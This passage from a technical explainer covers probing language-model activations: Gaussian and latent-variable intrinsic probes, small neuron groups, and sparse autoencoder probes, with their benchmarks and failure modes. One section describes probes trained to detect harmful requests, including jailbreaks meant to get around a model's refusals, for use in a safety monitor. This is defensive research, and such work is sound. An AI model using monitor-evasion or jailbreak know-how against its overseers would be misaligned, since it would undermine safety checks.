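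Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, solved this by modelling the activations themselves. For each value *v* of a property, such as singular or plural, they fit a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_v$ and full covariance $\Sigma_v$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value. For a subset *C* of the units, it is

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{v,C},\,\Sigma_{v,CC})}{\sum_{u} p(u)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{u,C},\,\Sigma_{u,CC})}$$

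where $h_C$ contains the activations of the chosen units and $p(v)$ is how common the value is. To read from units 3 and 7, we keep entries 3 and 7 of each mean and the two-by-two block of each covariance matrix where rows 3 and 7 meet columns 3 and 7. No retraining is necessary, because any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, with exactly those parameters. Because each value has its own covariance, the decoder can also use squares and products of units. With one shared covariance it would be LDA.

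Torroba Hennigen and colleagues combine the data with a prior centred on a diagonal covariance, which keeps the covariance matrix invertible when examples are scarce. At their settings, the prior has about as much weight as one training example, so it hardly shrinks the correlations. They then select 50 dimensions greedily, each time adding the one that gives the highest log-likelihood on validation data, and score the result on a separate test set.

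They applied the probe to grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. In multilingual BERT, a transformer with 768 dimensions per layer, about 35 dimensions were enough on average, and adding more helped little. In fastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector, about 10 were enough. Two BERT dimensions largely separated the English present tense from the past.

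The other 733 dimensions may also contain considerable grammatical information. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from BERT units, with chance at 50%. Accuracy was 81% with 30 randomly chosen units and 92% with 100, compared with 95% and 98% for the same numbers of units chosen by the best ranking they tested. A claim that a few units carry a property therefore needs a comparison with random sets of the same size.

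### How an information estimate can be negative

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured success mainly by mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Accuracy can look good for bad reasons. Their probe was right about 65% of the time on Latin, but so was always guessing the most common value. The normalised estimate of mutual information is

$$\text{NMI} = 1 - \frac{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log_2 p(v_n \mid h_n)}{H(V)}$$

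where $H(V)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the activation and the numerator is the average cost of the probe's predictions on *N* test words. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that only knows how common each value is scores 0.

This estimate can be negative, unlike true mutual information. For example, if $V$ has two equally common values, $H(V)$ is 1 bit. If a probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.99 for nine out of every ten words and one in a million for the tenth, its average cross-entropy loss is 2.0 bits and the NMI is −1.0, although the probe is right 90% of the time.

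The Gaussian probe fails in this way. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) tested it on 29 combinations of language and property in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. The table shows the average NMI for random subsets of BERT's dimensions.

| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 | 250 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 | −1,067 |
| Linear, trained on all dimensions | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
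| Linear, averaged over subsets | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The Gaussian probe's averages varied greatly between properties, and its accuracy was often higher than the other probes'. It usually identified the right value but was far too confident when it was wrong.

Stańczak and colleagues attribute this to dimensions that are not normally distributed. That is probably the main cause at 10 dimensions, where each value of the property has only 55 variances and covariances to estimate. With all 768 dimensions there are 295,296 to estimate, so estimation error probably also contributes. Inverting the covariance matrix makes both problems worse, as it does in LDA.

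### Averaging over subsets

The last row of the table is the alternative that Stańczak and colleagues propose. They treat the subset as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

$$p(v \mid h) = \sum_{C} p(v \mid C, h)\,p(C)$$

There are $2^{768}$ subsets of BERT's dimensions, so the training procedure samples them. Each step draws five subsets, sets the units outside each subset to zero, and updates one shared set of weights. The Poisson version includes each unit independently, with its own probability. The conditional Poisson version, shown in the table, first draws the size of the subset and then its members. Training also adjusts how likely each unit is to be drawn.

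This training discourages the weights from relying on particular combinations of units. A weight of −0.8 on D helps only when A is present, and without A it adds only noise. We can calculate the effect exactly for a simpler case, a linear probe that minimises squared error on centred activations and includes each unit with probability *q*. On average, the random omissions multiply every covariance between two units by *q*, relative to the variances. This is the shrinkage towards a diagonal matrix from the previous section, with α = 1 − *q*, so averaging over subsets moves a joint decoder part of the way towards an independent one.

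This reduces performance somewhat. With all 768 dimensions, the ordinary linear probe did better (0.78 against 0.71). On six properties for which Stańczak and colleagues could feasibly retrain a linear probe for every subset, retraining gave an NMI of 0.36 at 50 dimensions, compared with 0.21 for the shared weights.

The full-covariance Gaussian probe gives poor probabilities when it reads many units, but it may still be good for choosing a few. When Stańczak and colleagues selected dimensions greedily instead of at random, the Gaussian probe did slightly better than their own probe on the smallest subsets. It seems sensible to select a few dozen units with the Gaussian probe and then fit a penalised logistic regression to those units.

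### Do the rankings agree?

Researchers often judge a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing each ranking with each classifier, on 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In some of them, the Gaussian classifier did better with randomly chosen units than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked ones. Part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage came from memorising words' labels. But the linear classifier also did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it read only a few units, which memorisation by the Gaussian classifier can't explain. With larger sets, the linear ranking was better.

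Fan and colleagues measured how well six rankings agreed, without using classifiers. Their score compares a method's top units with a consensus ranking and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

| Ranking | Fitted jointly? | Agreement, parts of speech in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (Probeless) | No | 0.532 |
| Elastic net weights | Yes | 0.514 |
| L1 weights | Yes | 0.473 |
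| Overlap of high activations with the concept | No | 0.365 |
| L2 weights | Yes | 0.362 |
| Gaussian, greedy | Yes | 0.169 |
| Random | No | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless is the most consistent method and that the Gaussian ranking needs further investigation. But agreement between methods is weak evidence of quality. A method that selects units like D, which are informative only in combination, will disagree with methods that select A and B, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalises a method that selects different units. The high agreement between Probeless and the L1 and elastic net rankings suggests that many units with large weights are also informative by themselves.

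Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model used the selected units. They shifted the units' activations from the mean for one grammatical value towards the mean for another, and counted how often the model then predicted the same word in a different grammatical form. Probeless usually did best and needed fewer units. However, each unit's shift was proportional to the difference between its two means, so the units that Probeless selects also received the largest shifts. This favours Probeless whether or not the model relies on those units more than on others.

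### Small groups of neurons in current models

Recent work on larger models selects neurons by their effect on the output instead of by how well they decode a label. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what each group should do. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the token's log-probability. They linked neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, then divided the resulting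 graph into groups.

One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the divergence was 0.053. The ten were those six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

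Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect on the prediction, but removing several at once began to disrupt it. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore have missed the whole group. Similarly, a search for the smallest accurate decoder can stop after finding one of several redundant units and miss the others.

Shilov and colleagues could not reduce most predictions to small groups of neurons. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

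## Decoding from sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw units

Probes on small sets of neurons often decode poorly because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are non-zero. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept. Researchers hoped that a probe on a few latents would need less data and generalise better than a probe on thousands of raw units. In the broadest tests so far, probes on latents have usually done no better than ordinary logistic regression on the raw units, and often slightly worse.

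### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE first computes the latents $z$ from the activation $x$, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = f(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Wz + c$$

The first step is the encoder, in which the function $f$ sets most latents to zero. Each column of the matrix $W$, the dictionary, is a direction in activation space, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Training needs only activations, not labels. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 latents per entry of the residual stream, or 73,728 for the small model Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of text, which took about 12 hours on one GPU.

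Suppose a layer with two units stores three concepts along the directions (1, 0) for sport, (−0.6, 0.8) for food and (−0.6, −0.8) for French. A text about sport with strength 2 and food with strength 1 then has the activation

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.8)$$

Food lowers the first unit's activation, so that activation understates sport. An SAE with these three directions in its dictionary could recover the strengths as the latents (2, 1, 0). But the latents (3.2, 2, 1) rebuild exactly the same activation, as do infinitely many others. The SAE therefore needs a rule that favours having few active latents.

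The original rule adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

With λ = 0.08, the latents (3.2, 2, 1) have a loss of 0.496 and the correct latents (2, 1, 0) have a loss of 0.240. The lowest possible loss is 0.232, for (1.9, 0.9, 0). Minimizing the loss therefore gives the right concepts, but the strength of each is 0.1 too low.

Newer rules avoid this by controlling which latents are active instead of penalising their size. The table shows how each rule treats encoder outputs of (2.0, 0.3, −0.5, 1.1) before the SAE reconstructs the activation.

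| Rule | Latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU, which sets negative values to zero (used with the L1 penalty) | (2.0, 0.3, 0, 1.1) |
| TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values, here *k* = 2 | (2.0, 0, 0, 1.1) |
| JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold for each latent, here 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |

TopK allows every token the same number of active latents. The BatchTopK variant shares a budget of active latents across many tokens, so complicated tokens can use more. The average number of active latents per token is called L0.

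### From latents to a probe

Kantamneni and colleagues fit an SAE probe in three steps. They run the activation of each prompt's last token through the encoder. They then rank the latents by the absolute difference between their means in the two classes,

$$\Delta_j = \left|\,\bar{z}_{j}^{(1)} - \bar{z}_{j}^{(0)}\right|,$$

using only the training set, and keep the top *k*. Finally, they fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those latents. They mostly use *k* = 16, which gives a probe that is easy to inspect, and *k* = 128, which performs better.

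The ranking scores each latent separately, while the regression sets their weights jointly. A latent that is useful only for cancelling noise in another, like unit D in the previous section, won't be in the top *k*.

The argument for this procedure depends on the latents being closer to concepts than the raw units are. If "basketball" has its own latent, the probe needs only enough examples to find that latent. With 1,024 training prompts, a probe on 128 latents has eight examples per weight, whereas a probe on the raw units of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has less than one, because there are more than 1,024 units. A probe that reads a few concepts also has fewer chances to pick up accidental differences between the classes. The encoder's non-linearity could help as well. In the earlier example where one unit stored the difference between two rare concepts, a linear decoder recovered only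 half of each concept's variance, but two ReLU latents, one for positive values and one for negative, would recover nearly all of it.

The argument against decoding from latents is that encoding loses information. The latents can't contain more information about the label than the activation does, and no SAE reconstructs activations perfectly. SAE training also doesn't favour the information that a particular probe needs. Reconstruction error weights each direction by its variance, so an SAE could drop the sycophancy direction mentioned earlier, which has 0.1% of the variance, and still explain 99.9%. The dictionary may also contain only something close to the concept we want, such as "violent vocabulary" instead of "harmful request". The two could agree on nearly all the training data but disagree on new data.

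### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for it. The test sets had an average of 1,945 examples. The competing methods all read raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the principal components
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
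- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings of each method and chose among them using validation data. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to these five methods improves results. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the five alone and then with SAE probes included, and compared the test AUROC of the two choices. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

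Adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one of them scores best on validation data by luck, which could make SAE probes look worse on the test set. But in a direct comparison, the best SAE probe still did worse on average than the best baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also used test scores to choose the sparsity levels and values of *k*, which favoured the SAEs.

A concept-like basis should help most when good training data are hard to get, so they also tested four difficult conditions.

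| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test prompts | Often worse than logistic regression |

For label noise and distribution shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead of choosing the best method. The first three results and the plentiful-data result also held in Llama-3.1-8B, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks there. They did not repeat the distribution-shift test on Llama.

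The distribution-shift result is the most damaging, because better generalisation was one of the main reasons to expect an advantage from latents. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 in French ones. It did not respond at all to the French translation, so it represented something narrower than the concept.

Removing irrelevant latents helped only a little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions of the eight top latents for each of three tasks, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks but did not help on the third. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The descriptions weren't always a good guide to performance. On the living-room task, the latent for "scientific experiments", which o1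 ranked last, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The label depended on the request, not the answer, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if a trick in the prompt got the model to comply.

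They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test set used jailbreaks that were absent from training. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful. For example, the model's only task in a training prompt might be to count the words in a dangerous request.

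A linear probe on the raw units was nearly perfect even on the new data. The best single latent did worse. A probe on five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but generalised less well, although the team had expected it to generalise better.

The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, so the team considered whether they had been trained on too few conversations. Further training on chats improved the SAE probes, but not enough to match the linear probe. Some of the gap came from information lost by the SAE, since linear probes trained on its reconstructions generally did slightly worse than those trained on the original activations. The rest is harder to explain. The SAE may have failed to find a concept that the model uses, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

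The DeepMind team had trained and released the Gemma Scope SAEs, so it had good reason to hope for a better result. Afterwards it made SAE research a lower priority, citing this study and other negative results. However, the DeepMind study and the 113-task study are not fully independent, because they share two authors and a family of SAEs.

Marks, whose truth probes appeared earlier, replied that such experiments are weaker evidence about SAEs than the team suggested. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. A fairer test, in his view, would let people choose which latents a probe may use based on their meaning. The o1 ranking in the 113-task study automated this choice and helped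 only modestly.

His objection matters more for judging whether SAEs reveal a model's concepts than for choosing a decoder. If the linear probe detects more harmful requests on new data, someone building a monitor should use it, regardless of why it does better.

### Pooling over tokens

The most promising results for SAE probes come from reading every token instead of only the last one. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic (Bricken and colleagues, 2024) found that SAE probes were slightly better than probes on raw activations at detecting text related to biological weapons. Anthropic had developed some of the first SAEs for language models, so it had an interest in finding a practical use for SAEs. Its study also used only one dataset, which was not public.

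The Anthropic team took the maximum of each latent across all the tokens and trained a classifier on those maxima, then did the same with the raw units for comparison. This pooling rule suits latents much better than units. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. A raw unit, here an entry of the residual stream, is rarely zero and mixes many concepts, so its maximum may come from a token unrelated to the label. The residual stream also has no natural axes, so taking maxima along its entries is arbitrary.

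An attention probe is a fairer baseline. It reads raw activations and learns which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on a random sample of their tasks.

| SAE probes | Baselines | Tasks where an SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Best of last token and pooled | Best of last token and attention | 8.7% |

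Pooling therefore improves SAE probes, but it also improves probes trained on raw activations. When both could use pooling, SAE probes outperformed raw-activation probes on only a handful of tasks.

In a second positive study, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) pooled latents over tokens, set each to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, and read from all of them. They reported better results than baselines on safety-related datasets, but the baselines read only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues set their own pooled latents to 1 or 0, performance got worse.

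The choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that the two papers also differ in their models, data and classifiers. Testing how much the baseline explains would require running both teams' methods on the same data. Still, in the 113-task study, using a better baseline while keeping everything else the same removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

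### Do SAEs find real concepts?

If SAE probes do poorly because the latents match the model's concepts poorly, better SAEs might fix the problem. The match is hard to check because nobody has a list of a language model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

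When every direction was active equally often, TopK found 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. The other three SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, found three. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, the same three designs found 7–9% and TopK found 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. This suggests that an SAE is least likely to have latents for rare concepts, for which labelled examples are also likely to be scarce. However, the artificial directions were active independently of one another, unlike real concepts.

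The same study compared ordinary SAEs trained on real activations with SAEs that were partly random. One version kept a random dictionary and learned only the encoder. Another kept a random encoder, apart from its thresholds, and learned the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the single best latent could identify concepts such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. At an L0 of 225, a BatchTopK SAE with a random dictionary had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and one with a random encoder had an accuracy of 0.65.

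The likely reason is that, with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label by chance. A high score from a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated a concept, much as a good score from a few selected neurons means little until we compare it with the scores of randomly chosen neurons.

A third version started with random dictionary directions and trained them, keeping each one's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. It came close to the trained SAEs on almost every measure, including explained variance (0.79 against 0.85). But its directions can still learn a lot under this constraint. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that start, which is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions. The two fully frozen versions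 are better controls, and they explained only about 60% of the variance. An SAE clearly learns something about the activations from training, even if this barely improves its scores on the probing benchmark.

### Are the benchmarks good enough?

SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, may be too noisy to separate good SAEs from bad ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, checked whether scores rose during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

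Two tests failed badly, both of which measure how removing selected latents affects a probe. Both could give an SAE lower scores the longer it trained, and one of them, spurious correlation removal, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones on artificial data.

Tests that fit probes to a few latents did better, but their reliability depended on the number of datasets. In the original version, which uses five datasets, two single-latent scores from one run each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. With the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Korznikov and colleagues used the original version, and their main comparison was 0.69 for a partly random SAE against 0.72 for a trained one. They averaged that comparison over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but many of their other comparisons used one seed. The scores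 may be close partly because the test can't detect moderate differences in quality, which supports the paper's conclusion that current benchmarks can't certify an SAE.

Even with 113 datasets, probing scores did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in only one setting. Scores can also be near their maximum when an SAE's directions are inaccurate. On Chanin's artificial data, probes with 16 latents identified individual concepts with more than 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, although the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine several imperfect latents into a good decoder, so its accuracy is weak evidence that any one of them is right.

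### Massive activations

The share of variance that an SAE explains can also be misleading. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at certain token positions, often the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these massive activations can put 70–99.9% of a middle layer's variance along the first principal component.

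An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and earn a high score while missing much of everything else. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, and the SAE makes almost no error along it, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the first component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

In GPT-2, where $w_1$ is 0.97, the true error is about 33 times the reported one. An SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance therefore leaves about 13% of the variance outside the massive activations unexplained. The gap was largest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the massive activations unexplained. A probe usually depends on that variance, because massive activations tend to be similar whatever the text is about.

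Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions, then retrained the SAE from a different random start. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in the second SAE. Of 50 latents chosen at random, an average of only 19 to 27 would have no match in the five most affected models, which include GPT-2. Each SAE had split the dominant direction among a different group of latents. Removing one of these latents disrupts the balance between the others, so that latent seems important even if it represents nothing in particular.

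This probably doesn't explain the poor results of SAE probes on Gemma-2-9B. That model's first component accounts for a smaller share of the variance (70%), and about nine in ten of its top latents reappeared in a second SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also ranked latents by the difference between classes, not by the damage from removing them. The problem is more serious for anyone training a new SAE on a model such as Qwen.

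Delisle and Tan suggest subtracting the first component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this cut the error on the remaining variance by 34%. They also cite Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), who found that whitening the activations before training makes SAE probes more accurate but reconstruction worse. This fits the earlier analysis of linear decoders, in which most of the usable signal could lie along low-variance directions.

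### Finding what nobody labelled

SAEs are more useful when we don't yet know what to look for. Training a linear probe requires labels for a chosen concept, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidate concepts, many of which a language model has already described.

SAE latents can be used to check a dataset before training a probe on it. When Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the strongest responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, whereas the harmless ones included questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison described above, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. The SAE can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor, because the fault is in the data.

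Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent that responds mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often ended in a space. Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences and helped reveal errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical judgements. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels they checked.

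They could find the same faults without an SAE. They ran the logistic regression probe for AI-written text over more than two million tokens of other text, and its highest scores were also mostly on punctuation. But Kantamneni and Engels, in a post about the paper, say that the SAE made the work considerably easier because tools for browsing latents already exist. They also expect a probe to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest difference between the classes, because a probe gives one combined score, while an SAE lists the differences separately.

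Marks sees more value in using latents when a known but unwanted cue always accompanies the label. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every nurse is female. Those examples give no basis for training a probe to detect profession rather than gender. A person who can read descriptions of the latents can remove the ones about gender without collecting new labels. Marks and his colleagues had done this with a profession classifier. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which Marks accepts makes the result less impressive. A harder test would use a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

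## Dependencies among sparse autoencoder latents

A probe on SAE latents is easiest to interpret if each latent represents a separate fact about the input. The training loss of an ordinary SAE reflects a version of this assumption, but real concepts depend on one another. Because of this mismatch, the SAE can split one concept across several latents, and a probe then has to use them together to decode the concept.

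### The independence assumption in the loss

Bayes' rule leads to the L1 version of the SAE loss, and the derivation exposes what the penalty assumes. Suppose the activation $x_t$ at position *t* equals the reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each unit. Suppose also that, before seeing the activation, we expect each latent to be small, with a probability density proportional to $e^{-az}$ for values of zero or more. This expectation is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the activations given the latents. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable latents are the ones that minimise

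$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t \lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2 + a\sum_t\sum_j z_{t,j}$$

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²*a*. The second term came from the prior, so we can get the prior back by reversing the logarithm:

$$p(z) \propto \exp\Big(-a\sum_t\sum_j z_{t,j}\Big) = \prod_t\prod_j e^{-a z_{t,j}}$$

The prior has a separate factor for each latent at each position, so under this prior the value of one latent gives no information about any other latent, or about the same latent at the next position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this argument for positions in a text in *Priors in Time*, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) made it for image patches in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The same argument applies to different latents at a single position.

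Recipes might nearly always activate both a latent for flour and a latent for ovens. But the sparsity penalty for activating the flour latent is the same whether it activates alongside the ovens latent or a latent for passports. Shuffling each latent's values separately across all the texts would change the reconstruction error but not the total penalty.

TopK has no L1 penalty. It fixes the number of active latents, which makes them slightly dependent, because each active latent leaves one fewer place for the others. But it treats all sets of *k* latents as equally good, whether or not the latents belong together, and it still handles each position separately.

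Language models' activations do not fit this prior. In two models, Lubana and colleagues found that activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. The activations also occupied more dimensions as the text went on, whereas TopK allows the same number of active latents at every position.

The prior doesn't force the latents to be independent. If the concepts vary together, minimizing the reconstruction error can still produce latents that vary together. But when two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the penalty may favour the one that makes the dependence harder to see.

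### Absorption and splitting

Suppose a model represents sport along a direction *a* and basketball along a perpendicular direction *b*, each with strength 1. Every text about basketball is also about sport, so its activation is *a* + *b*. An SAE with one latent per concept needs both latents, at a penalty of 2λ. If the basketball latent's direction is instead $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The sport latent is then active for tennis and football but zero for basketball.

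Researchers call this absorption because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one. Absorption helps the SAE only because the concepts are dependent. If basketball sometimes appeared without sport, the SAE would also need the direction *b*.

Absorption is easy to overlook when decoding. If 30% of sport texts were about basketball, the sport latent would have perfect precision but a recall of only 70%, and its most strongly activating examples would all be about sport. A probe that uses both latents would identify every sport text.

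With enough latents, an SAE can do the same for every sport and drop the general latent. The concept of sport is then split across many latents, none of which detects sport in general.

### Days of the week and other curved sets

The values of some concepts form a curve or surface in activation space, which researchers call a manifold. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier is an example. Two latents with signed values could describe any point on a circle, but SAE latents can't be negative, so covering the whole circle takes more than two.

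Extra latents also reduce the penalty. If an SAE has *n* evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, reconstructing a point halfway between two neighboring directions requires both, with a total strength of $1/\cos(\pi/n)$. This is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by tiling the circle with latents that each cover a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, 2025) trained small SAEs on this problem and found that the loss kept falling gradually until dozens of latents covered the circle.

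A tight limit on the number of active latents has a similar effect. With only one active latent, each direction can reconstruct only one point on the circle, so neighbouring points need different latents. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if the limit is no larger than the manifold's dimension and reconstruction is accurate, the set of active latents must change even between nearby points.

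Latents that tile a common concept are not available for rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which the most common feature was a manifold that more latents could always approximate slightly better. The SAE learned only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to approximating the manifold. This would leave many rare concepts without a latent for a probe to read. The result depends on how quickly the benefit of extra latents runs out. When artificial activations varied in strength, so that the points filled a thick shell instead of a thin one, the benefit ran out early and the SAEs did not tile the shell. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real models.

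Tiling can also make decoding easier. If the seven days lay exactly on a circle in the order of the week, no linear probe on the two coordinates could separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. With one latent per day, a linear probe can separate them by giving only those three latents a positive weight.

### An Ising model of latents

The latents that tile a manifold form a group, but the SAE does not identify which latents belong to it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for such groups with the pairwise Ising model that Schneidman and colleagues had fitted to retinal cells. Each latent takes the place of a cell, with the value +1 when it is active and −1 when it is zero. The probability of a pattern again depends on a field $h_i$ for each latent and a coupling $J_{ij}$ for each pair.

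The field accounts for how often a latent is active overall. A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ means two latents are active together more often than expected from their fields and the other latents, and a negative coupling means they are active together less often than expected.

Unlike a correlation, a coupling between two latents accounts for the other latents. Suppose a latent for recipes has a coupling of 1 with a latent for flour and with a latent for ovens, the flour and oven latents have no coupling with each other, and all the fields are zero. The flour and oven latents still have a correlation of $\tanh^2(1) = 0.58$, entirely because both are coupled to the recipe latent.

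Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold, each with its own pattern of couplings.

| Regime | Active latents | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same few latents for every value | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Different latents for different regions | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Many overlapping, partly redundant latents | Positive and negative |

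A search for latents that are active together would miss a shattered group, because its members rarely are.

They first tested the method on artificial activations that mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when about four latents were active at a time. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when more were active, many were redundant at each point. The couplings still formed blocks that matched the true shapes.

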